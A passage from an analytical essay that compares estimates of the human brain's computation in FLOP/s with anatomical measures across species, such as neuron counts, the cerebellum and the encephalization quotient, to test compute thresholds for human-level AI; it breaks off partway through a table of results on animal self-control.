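Modeling the brain also requires computing when each neuron fires. In the simplest common models, a neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a set level, which takes about 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a set of equations for the electrical currents through a neuron's membrane, takes about 1.2 million. For 10¹¹ neurons, this comes to roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with the simple models and 10¹⁷ with Hodgkin–Huxley, both within Carlsmith's range.

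Carlsmith leaves open two larger ways his estimate could be too low. Learning changes synapses and neurons in ways that biologists only partly understand, and it could take more computation than he expects. Brains also use signals other than spikes, such as chemicals that spread through the tissue and affect many cells at once. Carlsmith accepts that these signals may be important, but he doubts that they add much to the total, because most are slower, less precise or less common than spikes.

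Merkle, Mead, de Garis and Kurzweil all arrive at about 10¹⁶ by some version of this multiplication. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Carlsmith points out about such estimates, they share one approach, and if that approach is wrong, none of the estimates is reliable.

### How complicated one neuron is

An estimate of 100 FLOP per spike would be too low if individual neurons did a lot of computing. Neurons receive most of their signals on branching fibres called dendrites. Signals that reach the same part of a branch at about the same time can have a combined effect larger than the sum of their separate effects, so a model that only adds them up may leave out something important.

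In a 2020 preprint that Carlsmith discusses, Beniaguev and colleagues tried to measure how complicated a single neuron is. They sent random inputs to the synapses of a pyramidal cell, a common type of neuron in the cerebral cortex, and trained an artificial neural network to predict the cell's response millisecond by millisecond. The network had seven layers of 128 channels each. It scored 0.991 at predicting spikes, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and it accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the cell's voltage.

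According to Open Philanthropy's summary, the result could suggest that a brain's worth of such networks would need about 10²¹ FLOP/s, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron. The total is ten thousand times the upper end of Carlsmith's mechanistic range.

However, the "cell" in this experiment was a detailed computer model of a neuron, and nobody knows how well such models match living cells. The result also shows only that a network of this size was enough. Ujfalussy and colleagues (2018) used a much simpler method to predict the voltage of a detailed model of a different cortical cell. They added up the inputs and applied a single nonlinear function to the total, which gave over 90% accuracy. The two teams used different cells, inputs and measures, so the results don't settle which kind of model a brain would need.

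Work on the retina also gives some support to simple models. In a 2016 talk, the neuroscientist Markus Meister described a model with one linear and one nonlinear step whose predictions correlated 80% with the responses of retinal cells to a film. The cells' responses to repeated showings of the film correlated with each other at about 85% to 90%, so a more elaborate model could explain little more, at least on this measure.

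Even a high score can mislead, because the missing few per cent might contain whatever the neuron contributes. Carlsmith compares these models to someone who can predict the volume, common sounds and turn-taking of a conversation but can't produce a meaningful sentence. To find out whether a model misses something important, researchers would need to know what task the neuron performs, and for most of the brain they don't. They also can't record or control all the inputs to a living neuron at once.

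This ignorance extends even to the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. A lack of computing power can hardly explain this, since simulating 302 neurons with the Hodgkin–Huxley equations would take less than 10⁹ FLOP/s.

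### What the brain's energy supply allows

The limit method needs little biological detail. At Landauer's limit, an ideal computer using the brain's 20 watts and erasing one bit per FLOP could perform about 7×10²¹ FLOP/s. Open Philanthropy estimates about 10²¹ for eight-bit operations, or about 10¹⁹ if each operation erases as many bits as it does in today's multiplier circuits.

These figures are ceilings for a conventional computer running on 20 watts. They are ceilings on the computation needed to match a brain only if a computer needs no more than about one FLOP for each bit the brain erases, which could be false. Proteins in a neuron simply interact, but a computer may need an enormous number of operations to calculate the result. In theory, the brain could also do a long computation while erasing very few bits, as a reversible computer would.

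Some of the experts Carlsmith consulted were nevertheless confident that the brain is far below the ceiling, mostly because biological hardware wastes energy. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Laughlin and colleagues (1998) that cells and synapses use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the physical minimum energy for the information they handle. If the whole brain were that wasteful, it would handle only about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ bits per second. The comparison is rough, and a bit is not a FLOP, but it gives some reason to doubt the estimates above 10²¹.

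### Measuring communication instead

In large computers, moving data often takes longer than the arithmetic, and processors sit idle while they wait for it. AI Impacts therefore measured the brain in traversed edges per second, or TEPS. A graph here is a set of points, some of them joined by lines called edges. In the standard TEPS test, a computer builds a large random graph and searches outwards from a starting point along its edges. The computer does little arithmetic at each step but has to keep fetching information from distant parts of its memory or from other processors, so its score mostly reflects how fast it communicates.

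No brain can take this test. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* instead treats the brain as a graph already, with neurons as points and synapses as edges, and counts a spike crossing a synapse as one traversal:

(1.8 to 3.2)×10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = (0.18 to 6.4)×10¹⁴ TEPS

Grace (2015), in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, concluded that the human brain was between one and thirty times as powerful as the American supercomputer Sequoia, measured in traversed edges per second (TEPS). Sequoia then held the record, at 2.3×10¹³ TEPS.

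Communication is worth measuring because AI Impacts estimates that it uses at least 10% of the brain's energy, and because spikes are easier to count than whatever operations the brain performs. But the comparison assumes that following one edge does the same work as one spike. It also assumes that the shape of the graph makes little difference, although each point in the test has about 32 connections and each neuron has several thousand. A computer can also run its search on any graph, while the brain can use only its own network.

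TEPS estimates use the number of synapses and their firing rate, which are also the first two factors in the mechanistic method. They leave out the third and most disputed factor, the number of operations per spike. The inputs are therefore less independent than AI Impacts suggests when it describes TEPS as a relatively independent complement to estimates of computation.

The group reintroduces that factor when it converts the result to FLOP/s. Eight supercomputers it examined had fairly similar ratios of communication to computation, with about 530 FLOP per traversed edge. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁶ to 3×10¹⁷ FLOP/s if it has the same ratio. This conversion assigns about 530 FLOP to each spike, over five times Carlsmith's upper figure, based on how engineers build supercomputers. The group says it has not investigated whether brains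 have a similar ratio.

Paul Christiano used a similar argument to reach a much lower figure. He roughly estimated the brain's capacity for communication and thought it was comparable or inferior to that of a V100, a graphics chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020. The V100 performs up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so perhaps the brain needs no more than that. Carlsmith did not check either argument in detail.

### Copying the brain at different levels of detail

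In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) asked the more demanding question of what it would take to scan a particular brain and run a software model of it that behaves essentially as the original would. They call such a model an emulation. In their sense, an emulation has to reproduce all the relevant properties of a system, including how its internal states cause one another, while a simulation needs to reproduce only some of its properties.

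Since nobody knows which properties are relevant, they calculated the cost at several levels. They multiplied the number of things to track by the operations for each one and by the number of updates per second. For the small molecules involved in metabolism, for example, they divided the brain into 10¹⁶ compartments with 100 substances in each:

10¹⁸ quantities × 10³ FLOP × 10⁴ updates per second = 10²⁵ FLOP/s

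| Level of detail | What the computer tracks | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | 10¹³ connections between groups | 10¹⁵ |
| Spiking neurons | 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ connections | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrical state within neurons | 10¹⁵ compartments | 10²² |
| Metabolism | 10¹⁸ quantities | 10²⁵ |
| Proteins | 10¹⁹ quantities | 10²⁶ |
| States of protein complexes | 10²⁰ quantities | 10²⁷ |
| Distribution of protein complexes | 10²¹ quantities | 10³⁰ |
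| Single molecules | 10²⁵ molecules | 10⁴³ |

Participants in a 2007 workshop behind the roadmap mostly expected the right level of detail to lie between spiking neurons and metabolism, which corresponds to 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Carlsmith warns that people who attended a workshop on brain emulation were unlikely to be representative.

Sandberg and Bostrom's arithmetic is rough in places. Carlsmith notes that their entry for spiking neurons doesn't fit their method, since 10¹⁵ connections at 10 FLOP and 1,000 updates per second would require 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. An appendix also estimates that simulating a brain of 10¹⁵ compartments with the Hodgkin–Huxley equations would take 1.2×10¹⁸ FLOP/s. This appears to treat 1,200 operations per millisecond as 1,200 per second, and correcting it gives 1.2×10²¹. Sandberg and Bostrom were forecasting when emulation would become affordable, and on their assumptions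 a factor of ten changed the date by only about five years. Errors of this size are serious for a threshold meant to distinguish one species from another.

The most detailed rows also measure the computation needed to simulate the brain, which is different from how much the brain computes. A commenter on the AI Impacts page notes that simulating a few thousand molecules in real time takes a powerful computer, while even a small chip can perfectly emulate a Z80, a simple processor from the 1970s. That doesn't mean the molecules compute more than the Z80. By the same reasoning, most of the 10⁴³ FLOP/s for single molecules goes to simulating chemistry. De Garis's hand-held "godlike" machine, at 10⁴⁰ bit flips per second, would be at least a thousand times too slow to simulate one human brain this way.

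### The spread in published estimates

AI Impacts reports that published estimates range from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOPS. The group took most of these figures from a table in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap without checking them, and it says some don't look credible. It has not substantially reviewed the literature since 2015.

One of the lowest estimates is Merkle's 10¹² to 10¹⁴, which he scaled up from the retina much as Moravec did. Another low estimate, 2×10¹², appears to be a mistake. It assumes at least 50 billion neurons with 20,000 synapses each, firing 40 times a second. Those numbers multiply to 4×10¹⁶, and the lower figure results from leaving out the synapses.

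The top of the range is even less certain. It comes from Jack Tuszynski's suggestion that microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells, store bits that switch within nanoseconds. Sandberg and Bostrom list his estimate as 10²⁸ FLOPS, but Carlsmith gives 10²¹ for the same source. For an estimate by the philosopher Paul Thagard, who counts proteins as processors, Sandberg and Bostrom give 10²³ and Carlsmith gives 10²¹. With Carlsmith's figures, the top of the range would fall to about 10²¹, and the range would span about nine powers of ten instead of sixteen.

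Few of these authors were wrong about the same fact. Most of the basic quantities, such as the number of neurons, vary by a factor of ten or so between them. The larger differences come from choosing to count synapses, proteins or microtubules, and that choice depends on what the estimate is for:

| Estimate | FLOP/s | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Retina, Moravec's program | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ | How much would efficient programs need to do the brain's tasks? |
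| Retina, neural networks | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ | How much would networks like today's need? |
| Visual cortex | 10¹³ to 3×10¹⁷ | The same, judging by image recognition |
| Signals at synapses | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | How much would a model of the brain's signalling need? |
| Energy limit | At most 7×10²¹ | How much could a conventional computer do on 20 watts? |
| TEPS, converted | 10¹⁶ to 3×10¹⁷ | How much does a supercomputer with the brain's communication speed usually have? |
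| Emulation | 10¹⁵ to 10⁴³ | How much would a copy at a chosen level of detail need? |

Carlsmith's overall conclusion is about how much computation it takes to do the tasks a brain can do, by whatever method. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough with the right software, and he puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at under 10%, which leaves somewhat less than half for the range in between. These probabilities are his personal judgments. He interviewed more than thirty experts but warns that the way he found them may have favoured people sympathetic to lower numbers. He also finds the arguments for going below his mechanistic range stronger than those for going above it. One is that evolution could never redesign the brain from scratch, so an engineer might find a more efficient way to do the same things.

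### How far the threshold moves

A human-level threshold of 10¹⁶ operations per second would be ten times what the human brain performs if Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ is right, and a hundred times on Moravec's figure. If the emulation workshop was right, the brain would exceed the threshold by a factor of between a hundred and a billion. Setting the threshold to match an estimate avoids this mismatch but leaves the threshold uncertain by four powers of ten on Carlsmith's mechanistic range alone, and by 28 on Sandberg and Bostrom's range.

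A chimpanzee's brain has about a third of the mass of a human's. If a human brain performs 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, scaling by mass gives about 3×10¹⁷ FLOP/s for a chimpanzee's, which is thirty times a human threshold of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s estimated by another method. A threshold from one method is therefore useless for judging an animal whose brain was measured by another.

Using the same method for both species removes much of this uncertainty. If a spike takes the same number of FLOP in humans and chimpanzees, whether 1 or 10,000, that number cancels out of the ratio between the two brains' totals. The ratio then depends only on how many synapses each brain has and how often they fire. This assumes that neurons in the two species are equally complicated. It also means that the ratio adds no information about computation beyond synapse counts and firing rates.

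## Which animals pass when brains are compared by anatomy

Nobody has counted the synapses in a whole elephant or chimpanzee brain, so researchers compare brain mass or the number of neurons. Neuron counts are much harder to obtain than brain mass, which is easy to measure. For one species of whale, the two main counting methods give results that differ by a factor of four.

### Two ways of counting neurons

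The older method, stereology, estimates the number of neurons from a sample. Researchers cut the brain into thin slices, pick some at regular intervals, and count the neurons that fall inside small frames under a microscope. They then scale the count up to the volume of the whole structure.

The newer method, the isotropic fractionator, which Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent introduced in 2005, destroys the brain's structure before counting its cells. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, used it on the right half of one whale's brain. They cut the cortex into 148 blocks and ground up each block in detergent, which breaks open the cells but leaves their nuclei whole. They shook the liquid to spread the nuclei evenly, dyed the DNA, counted the nuclei in four tiny samples and scaled up to the full volume. To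 find what share of the nuclei came from neurons, they added an antibody that attaches to NeuN, a protein found there, and checked at least 500 nuclei per block. Each neuron has one nucleus, so the number of neuronal nuclei is the number of neurons. They doubled the result to cover both halves.

This gave 3.2 billion neurons in the cortex. In 2007, Eriksen and Pakkenberg had used stereology on the same species and found 12.8 billion.

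The disagreement is even larger for the long-finned pilot whale, a big dolphin. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, used stereology to estimate that its neocortex, the main part of the cortex, has about 37 billion neurons. This is over twice the human average, and they concluded that no other mammal studied has as many. Kazu, Maldonado and colleagues (2014), in *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla*, studied the whales' hoofed relatives and predicted that a pilot whale's cortex would have only about 3 billion.

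Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues think the high counts come from sampling too little. The 2007 count used 12 or 13 of more than 3,000 slices and included at most 215 neurons per brain, which they estimate at less than one neuron per counting frame. But a small sample mainly makes an estimate noisy and doesn't by itself make it too high. If the frames were placed at random, a count of 215 would have a typical error of about 7%. Sampling unusually dense regions wouldn't explain the gap either. A total of 12.8 billion neurons would require about 11,300 per milligram of grey matter, which contains most of the cortex's neurons, but the densest block in the new study had 4,510.

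Oversampling the dense layers within each region could explain it. *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums may limit dive times* (Ridgway et al., 2019) reports that neurons in a common dolphin's cortex are over 17 times as dense in the second layer as in the outermost layer. The paper's average density for the whole cortex is probably too high, because it gives every layer equal weight even though the sparse outermost layer is relatively thick in whales and dolphins. It isn't clear whether anything similar affected the counts for minke and pilot whales.

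The newer method could also undercount neurons, because if the antibody missed some, the researchers would have counted them as other kinds of cell. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues point out that they found the expected number of other cells, 133 billion in the cortex, but this is only weak evidence against such an error, since 9.6 billion misclassified neurons would change that number by only 7%. The whale's cerebellum provides stronger evidence. The same procedure found 54 billion neurons there, about as many as its mass would predict, so the antibody evidently worked on at least part of this brain. Other researchers have also compared the two methods side by side, with more thorough sampling, and found that they agree.

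The lower whale counts therefore seem more likely to be right, but the minke figure comes from one animal and the pilot whale's 3 billion is still a prediction. It comes from a formula that fits whales and hoofed mammals, where *M* is brain mass in grams:

cortical neurons ≈ 2.5×10⁷ × *M*⁰·⁶

For primates, the multiplier is about 2.7×10⁷ and the exponent is 0.93. Doubling brain mass therefore adds about 90% more cortical neurons in primates but only about 50% in whales and their relatives. The formulas are rough, since the primate formula gives humans 24.5 billion cortical neurons but the measured average is 16.3 billion. However, the whale formula would have to be wrong by a factor of twelve for the pilot whale to have 37 billion.

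### Nine animals on four measures

The table also lists the encephalization quotient, or EQ, which is an animal's brain mass divided by the brain mass expected for its body size. An EQ of 2 means the brain is twice as heavy as expected.

| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex or pallium | EQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,460 g | 86 billion | 16.3 billion | 7–8 |
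| Chimpanzee | 449 g | 28 billion | 6–7 billion | 2.2–2.5 |
| Gorilla | 574 g | 33 billion | 8–9 billion | 1.4–1.8 |
| African elephant | 4,619 g | 257 billion | 5.6 billion | 1.3–2.0 |
| Pilot whale | About 2,800 g | No reliable count | 3 billion (predicted) or 37 billion (stereology) | About 3 |
| Minke whale | 2,684 g | 57 billion | 3.2 billion (fractionator) or 12.8 billion (stereology) | 0.6 |
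| Raven | 14 g | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion | 2.5 |
| Mouse | 0.4 g | 71 million | 14 million | 0.5 |
| Honeybee | 0.001 g | About 1 million | No cortex | Not defined |

The elephant's counts come from *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014), for which the researchers dissolved the brain of one adult male. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues report most of the other cortical counts for mammals. The gorilla's cortical figure and the totals for the two apes are partly calculated from scaling rules. The pilot whale's brain mass is that of a close relative, the short-finned pilot whale, and its EQ is a general figure for whales and dolphins. The raven's counts come from Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues (2016), and the mouse's from Herculano-Houzel and two colleagues (2006).

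A species' average neuron count can hide a lot of variation between individuals. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, compares three studies of the human cortex whose average neuron counts were 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion. Individual counts ranged from 7.2 to 32 billion. Some of that range must come from differences in method, but within each study some people had about twice as many neurons as others.

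### Moving the threshold

The table below shows which animals would pass if we called every animal above a certain value on one of these measures human-level. It uses the lower counts for whales and leaves the pilot whale out of the comparison by total neurons.

| Measure | Threshold | Animals that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Brain mass | 400 g | Elephant, both whales, human, gorilla, chimpanzee |
| | 1,000 g | Elephant, both whales, human |
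| | 2,000 g | Elephant, both whales |
| Total neurons | 25 billion | Elephant, human, minke whale, gorilla, chimpanzee |
| | 50 billion | Elephant, human, minke whale |
| | 100 billion | Elephant |
| Cortical neurons | 5 billion | Human, gorilla, chimpanzee, elephant |
| | 10 billion | Human |
| | 20 billion | None |
| EQ | 1 | Human, pilot whale, raven, chimpanzee, gorilla, elephant |
| | 2 | Human, pilot whale, raven, chimpanzee, perhaps elephant |
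| | 5 | Human |

Elephants pass any threshold on brain mass or total neurons that humans pass. Cortical neurons and EQ both allow a threshold that only humans pass, but the one for cortical neurons depends on which whale counts are right. With the stereology counts, both whales pass at 10 billion, and the pilot whale is the only animal that passes at 20 billion. A threshold of 10 billion would also exclude some of the people in the review, including the one with 7.2 billion cortical neurons, which is fewer than the estimate for a gorilla.

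The same problem appears when the threshold is in operations per second. Moravec's figures for the retina amount to about 50,000 million instructions per second for each gram of tissue. Applying that rate to whole brains gives:

- elephant: 4,619 g × 5×10¹⁰ ≈ 2.3×10¹⁴ instructions per second
- pilot whale: 2,800 g × 5×10¹⁰ ≈ 1.4×10¹⁴
- human: 1,460 g × 5×10¹⁰ ≈ 7.3×10¹³
- chimpanzee: 449 g × 5×10¹⁰ ≈ 2.2×10¹³

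Moravec rounded the human figure up to 10¹⁴. With a threshold of exactly 10¹⁴, the elephant and the pilot whale pass but the human does not. The human also passes at 5×10¹³, and the chimpanzee at 2×10¹³.

### What a ratio between species can settle

Humans have about 3.3 times the brain mass of chimpanzees, 3.1 times as many neurons, and 2.3 to 2.7 times as many cortical neurons. These differences are each about half an order of magnitude or less. By comparison, Carlsmith's estimate of the computation needed to model the brain's signalling spans four orders of magnitude, and published estimates as a whole span as many as sixteen.

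A defender of thresholds can reply that this comparison is unfair, because errors that affect both species equally cancel out of the ratio. This is right up to a point. Researchers can rank closely related species and roughly estimate the gap between them, even if the human figure is a hundred times too high.

Comparing brains by anatomy doesn't help anyone decide where to put the threshold. If a chimpanzee brain performs a third as many operations per second as a human brain, a threshold of 10¹⁶ separates the two species only when the human figure is between 10¹⁶ and 3×10¹⁶. Both species fail below that range and pass above it. The range covers only about an eighth of the four powers of ten that Carlsmith's estimate spans. Nor does the error in the estimate cancel when a brain is compared with a computer, because the computer's operations are counted directly.

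The ratios between animals are also small compared with the multiples in the literature on superintelligence. A human has about 90,000 times as many neurons as a honeybee, a difference of about five powers of ten. De Garis puts 24 powers of ten between a human and a hand-held godlike machine. The ratios alone are no reason to think that the half power of ten between chimpanzees and humans matters more than any other.

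The reply also works only if the errors are shared, and for distant species they may not be. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues estimate that neurons in the elephant's cortex, including their branches, are on average 10 to 40 times larger than those in other mammals. Larger neurons have room for more synapses. The human cortex has 2.9 times as many neurons as the elephant's, so the elephant's cortex has more synapses in total if its neurons average more than 2.9 times as many synapses as human ones.

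An elephant's cortex could plausibly have more synapses than a human's. It contains about 1,430 grams of grey matter, while the densities in the elephant paper imply roughly 760 grams for a human. If a gram holds the same number of synapses in both species, the elephant's cortex has nearly twice as many. Someone could keep the elephant below humans by counting cortical neurons instead, but most brain-compute estimates start from synapses, so the comparison would no longer use the quantity that produced the threshold.

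Brain size isn't a reliable guide to synapses across all species, though. The minke whale has a much larger brain than the giraffe, but Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues cite evidence that its cortical neurons have shorter branches and fewer spines, the small bumps that receive many of a neuron's signals.

### Converting animal brains into FLOP/s

In *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, Ma and Guo (2025) estimate the computing power of roundworm, fruit fly, ant, mouse and human brains in FLOP/s. They propose that the brain stores and processes information in small groups of neurons, which they model as spheres. Their estimate for the human brain is four orders of magnitude higher than for the mouse brain.

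They use two formulas. The simpler one is:

FLOP/s = neurons × FLOP per spike × spikes per second

Ma and Guo count each spike as one operation for nearly every synapse on the neuron, and they assume 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron. For humans, this gives 8.6×10¹⁶ to 1.72×10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The result depends heavily on the firing rate. Ma and Guo use 1,000 to 2,000 spikes per second, the fastest a neuron could fire if it spiked again as soon as it recovered. At Carlsmith's average rates of 0.1 to 1 spike per second, the same formula gives about 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

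The other formula starts from how much information the brain could store and gives 6.24×10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Ma and Guo calculate the storage by assuming that neurons can distinguish moments as little as 5×10⁻⁴⁴ seconds apart. This is the Planck time, which physicists often treat as the shortest meaningful interval, and a spike lasts about 10⁴⁰ times as long. They argue that the result is reasonable because it would need at least 2.37 watts under Landauer's limit, and the brain uses about 3 watts for computing and communication. But this shows only that the limit doesn't rule the figure out, and it wouldn't rule out many much lower figures either.

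The paper does not include apes, elephants or whales, but the simpler formula is proportional to the number of neurons, so it is easy to extend to them. If an elephant had the same number of synapses per neuron and the same firing rates as a human, its 257 billion neurons would give 2.6×10¹⁷ to 5.1×10¹⁸ FLOP/s, three times the human figure. The elephant's place in the species table is therefore the same whether brains are compared by neurons or by FLOP/s.

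### Leaving out the cerebellum

Defenders of an anatomical threshold can try to repair it by counting something else. Each such change moves humans up the ranking, so it matters whether there is any other reason to make it.

The most obvious part to exclude from the count is the cerebellum, which holds 251 billion of the elephant's 257 billion neurons. Outside the cerebellum, an elephant has about 6.3 billion neurons and a human about 17 billion.

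In 2014, Feng Yu and colleagues described a 24-year-old woman in China who was born without a cerebellum. Scans showed fluid in its place. She had not spoken clearly until she was six or walked on her own until she was seven, and her walk was still unsteady and her speech slightly slurred. But she understood what people said to her, and she was married and had a daughter. If the rest of her brain was typical, she had about 17 billion neurons, a fifth of the usual number and well below the chimpanzee's 28 billion. Any threshold on total neurons high enough to exclude chimpanzees would then exclude her too.

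The case of the woman born without a cerebellum is strong evidence against counting every neuron equally, and it doesn't depend on wanting humans to rank above elephants. But it doesn't justify ignoring the cerebellum completely. Her development was slow, and other people with the condition have had varying degrees of difficulty with language and reasoning. Because her brain grew without a cerebellum from the start, other regions may also have taken over some of its work.

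It might be fairer to discount only some of the elephant's cerebellar neurons. Most mammals have about four neurons in the cerebellum for every one in the cortex, but the elephant has 45. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suggest that the extra neurons handle signals from the trunk and very low-pitched calls, and so have little to do with thinking. Counting only the usual proportion reduces the elephant's total to about 30 billion neurons, close to the chimpanzee's.

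The explanation is plausible for elephants but less convincing for other animals with unusual ratios. The brown bear has 37 cerebellar neurons for every cortical one, which a trunk can't explain. The researchers suggest that bears lose cortical neurons because of the same energy shortage that drives them to hibernate. The minke whale has 17 cerebellar neurons for every cortical one, perhaps because of the sounds it uses to navigate, but bats that navigate by echoes have the ordinary ratio. Because each exception has a different explanation, it is hard to know in advance which neurons to discount.

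### Counting only the cortex

Humans rank first when only cortical neurons are counted, as long as the lower whale counts are right. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues call the number of neurons in the pallium the strongest anatomical correlate of cognitive ability across vertebrates. Experiments have to test how well it predicts behaviour, but the history of the measure gives some reason for caution.

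Before they counted the elephant's neurons, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues had proposed that cognitive ability depends on the combined number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum. The elephant has 256 billion of these neurons, and humans have about 85 billion. After the count, the researchers concluded that the result supports a link with the cortex alone. The elephant's unusual ratio of cerebellar to cortical neurons gave them a reason for the change, but the elephant is not an independent test of a hypothesis that they narrowed after counting its neurons.

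The same paper opens with the question of what explains the superior abilities of humans over animals with larger brains. On measures others had tried, it notes that humans rank behind several other species in brain mass, cortex mass and cortical folding. Humans lead clearly on EQ, and only narrowly on the cortex's share of brain mass. It is reasonable to look for a measure on which humans lead if they do have greater abilities, but humans are only one species, and with enough measures to choose from, some will put them first by chance, so a good measure also has to rank the other animals correctly.

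Cortical neuron counts are better than brain mass for comparing animals in at least one respect. They place the raven (1.2 billion neurons in a 14-gram brain) fairly close to the rhesus monkey (1.7 billion in a 93-gram brain), although this similarity has no bearing on whether humans rank first.

The minke whale provided a fairer test of the neuron-scaling rules, which predicted 3.4 billion neurons for a cortex of its size. The count was 3.2 billion. This confirms how the number of neurons grows with the size of the cortex, but it does not show that the number determines how intelligent an animal is. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues say that their comparison assumes neurons are equally capable in different species.

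A compute threshold based only on the cortex is also hard to apply. Anyone using it has to recalculate the human figure without the rest of the brain, then decide which of a computer's operations correspond to the cortex, even though a chip isn't divided into a cortex and other regions.

### Adding packing density and conduction speed

In 2005, before anyone had counted an elephant's neurons by dissolving its brain, the biologists Gerhard Roth and Ursula Dicke estimated that humans have 11.5 billion cortical neurons and elephants 11 billion. Because the counts were almost equal, they looked for other differences. In a 2016 review, they argued that intelligence in mammals best fits a combination of the number of cortical neurons, how densely they are packed, the distance between them, and how fast signals travel along their fibres. Together these determine what they call information-processing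 capacity. Humans rank highest on this measure, followed by the great apes and then monkeys. Elephants and whales rank much lower because their neurons are widely spaced and their fibres conduct signals slowly.

These factors belong in the comparison because signals that travel a shorter distance at a higher speed arrive sooner, so the parts of the brain can exchange more information in a given time. But spacing alone has a modest effect. Human grey matter has 21,450 neurons per milligram and the elephant's has 3,661, so neighbouring neurons are about 1.8 times as far apart in the elephant.

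Packing density can't rank animals by itself, because the mouse has over 122,000 neurons per milligram, nearly six times as many as a human. It has to be combined with the number of neurons, and the ranking depends on how the two are combined. For example, multiplying them increases the human lead over the elephant from about 3 times to 17 times, but cuts the human lead over the mouse from about 1,200 times to 200. Using the distance between neurons instead of their density would change these leads much less. Physics shows that both spacing and speed should matter, but not how much weight to give each.

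Spacing and speed are no longer needed to explain why the elephant ranks well behind humans, because it has 5.6 billion cortical neurons instead of 11 billion. The new count somewhat supports these factors, since they also placed the elephant behind humans and the count was made later by a different method. They may still help explain why birds with very small, densely packed brains do so well.

Dicke and Roth's measure doesn't support a threshold in operations per second. Two brains with the same number of synapses and the same firing rates perform the same number of operations per second, even if signals take twice as long to arrive in one of them. Their measure may well be better than an operation count, but using it means giving up the idea that the operation count separates humans from other animals.

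### Correcting for body size

EQ is the oldest of these repairs. The psychologist Harry Jerison calculated the expected brain mass of a mammal from its body mass, with both in grams:

expected brain mass = 0.12 × (body mass)^⅔

A person who weighs 65 kilograms has an expected brain mass of 194 grams. The actual brain mass is 1,460 grams, which gives an EQ of 7.5. A five-tonne elephant has an expected brain mass of about 3,500 grams and an actual brain mass of 4,619 grams, which gives an EQ of 1.3. Other sources give different figures, such as the 2.0 in *Aging*, a review of elephant biology, because they use different animals or a different formula.

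The correction assumes that a larger body needs more brain just to run it, and that only the rest is available for thinking. If so, subtracting the expected mass would make more sense than dividing by it. Subtracting leaves a human with about 1,270 grams to spare and this elephant with nearly as much, about 1,110 grams. *Aging* gives the average adult elephant brain as about 5 kilograms. An elephant with a brain of that mass and the same body would have about 1,490 grams to spare and would come first.

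The neuron counts also cast doubt on the idea that a much larger body needs more neurons, at least outside the cortex and cerebellum. In those regions, which include the brainstem, elephants and humans both have about 0.7 billion neurons. The minke whale has only 88 million there, although the species averages nearly seven tonnes. The elephant's cerebellum might be enormous partly because it helps move the body and trunk, but then it would be better to discount the cerebellum directly than to adjust the whole brain for body mass.

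EQ also ranks other animals badly. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues point out that the African elephant's EQ is similar to that of a squirrel or a camel, and that capuchin monkeys have a higher EQ than the great apes, although great apes behave more flexibly. If the 65-kilogram person doubled in weight, their EQ would fall from 7.5 to 4.7, below one published figure of 5.3 for the bottlenose dolphin. Jerison's formula is meant for comparing species averages, and this drop shows that EQ doesn't measure anything an individual brain can do.

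Of the four repairs, this one has the weakest independent support, and it has appealed mainly because it puts humans well ahead. It is also the least suited to a compute threshold, because the expected brain mass comes from a trend among mammals that doesn't apply to a computer, which has no body.

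## What behavioural experiments show about brain capacity

Deciding which part of the brain to count requires behavioural evidence as well as anatomy. Researchers have to give the same test to animals with different brains and see which brain measure best predicts their scores. That measure is the most likely to track ability. Such comparisons are rare because few tasks suit species as different as sparrows and gorillas.

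### Self-control in 36 species

In *The evolution of self-control* (2014), Evan MacLean and colleagues gave two tasks to 567 animals from 36 species. In one, the cylinder task, an animal first learns to take food from an opaque tube through one of its open ends. The experimenter then swaps in a transparent tube, and the animal has to go round to an end instead of reaching straight for the visible food and hitting the wall. Each animal had ten trials.

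The A-not-B task comes from Jean Piaget's work with infants. The animal gets used to finding food under container A. The experimenter then moves the food to container B in full view, and the animal fails if it doesn't search there.

The great apes scored highest. Across all 36 species, absolute brain size predicted scores better than social group size did. Brain size relative to body size had no significant effect across the full set, although it did help predict scores among the primates. This counts against the encephalization quotient, but 23 of the species were primates and only seven were birds.

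Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues repeated the cylinder task with five ravens, ten New Caledonian crows and ten jackdaws (*Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, 2016). The table compares these birds' scores with the best scores from the earlier study.

| Species | Brain volume (cm³) | Correct trials |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 368.4 | 100% |
| Raven | 14.5 | 100% |
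| Orangutan | 377.4 | 99.1% |
| Jackdaw | 5.2 | 97.0% |
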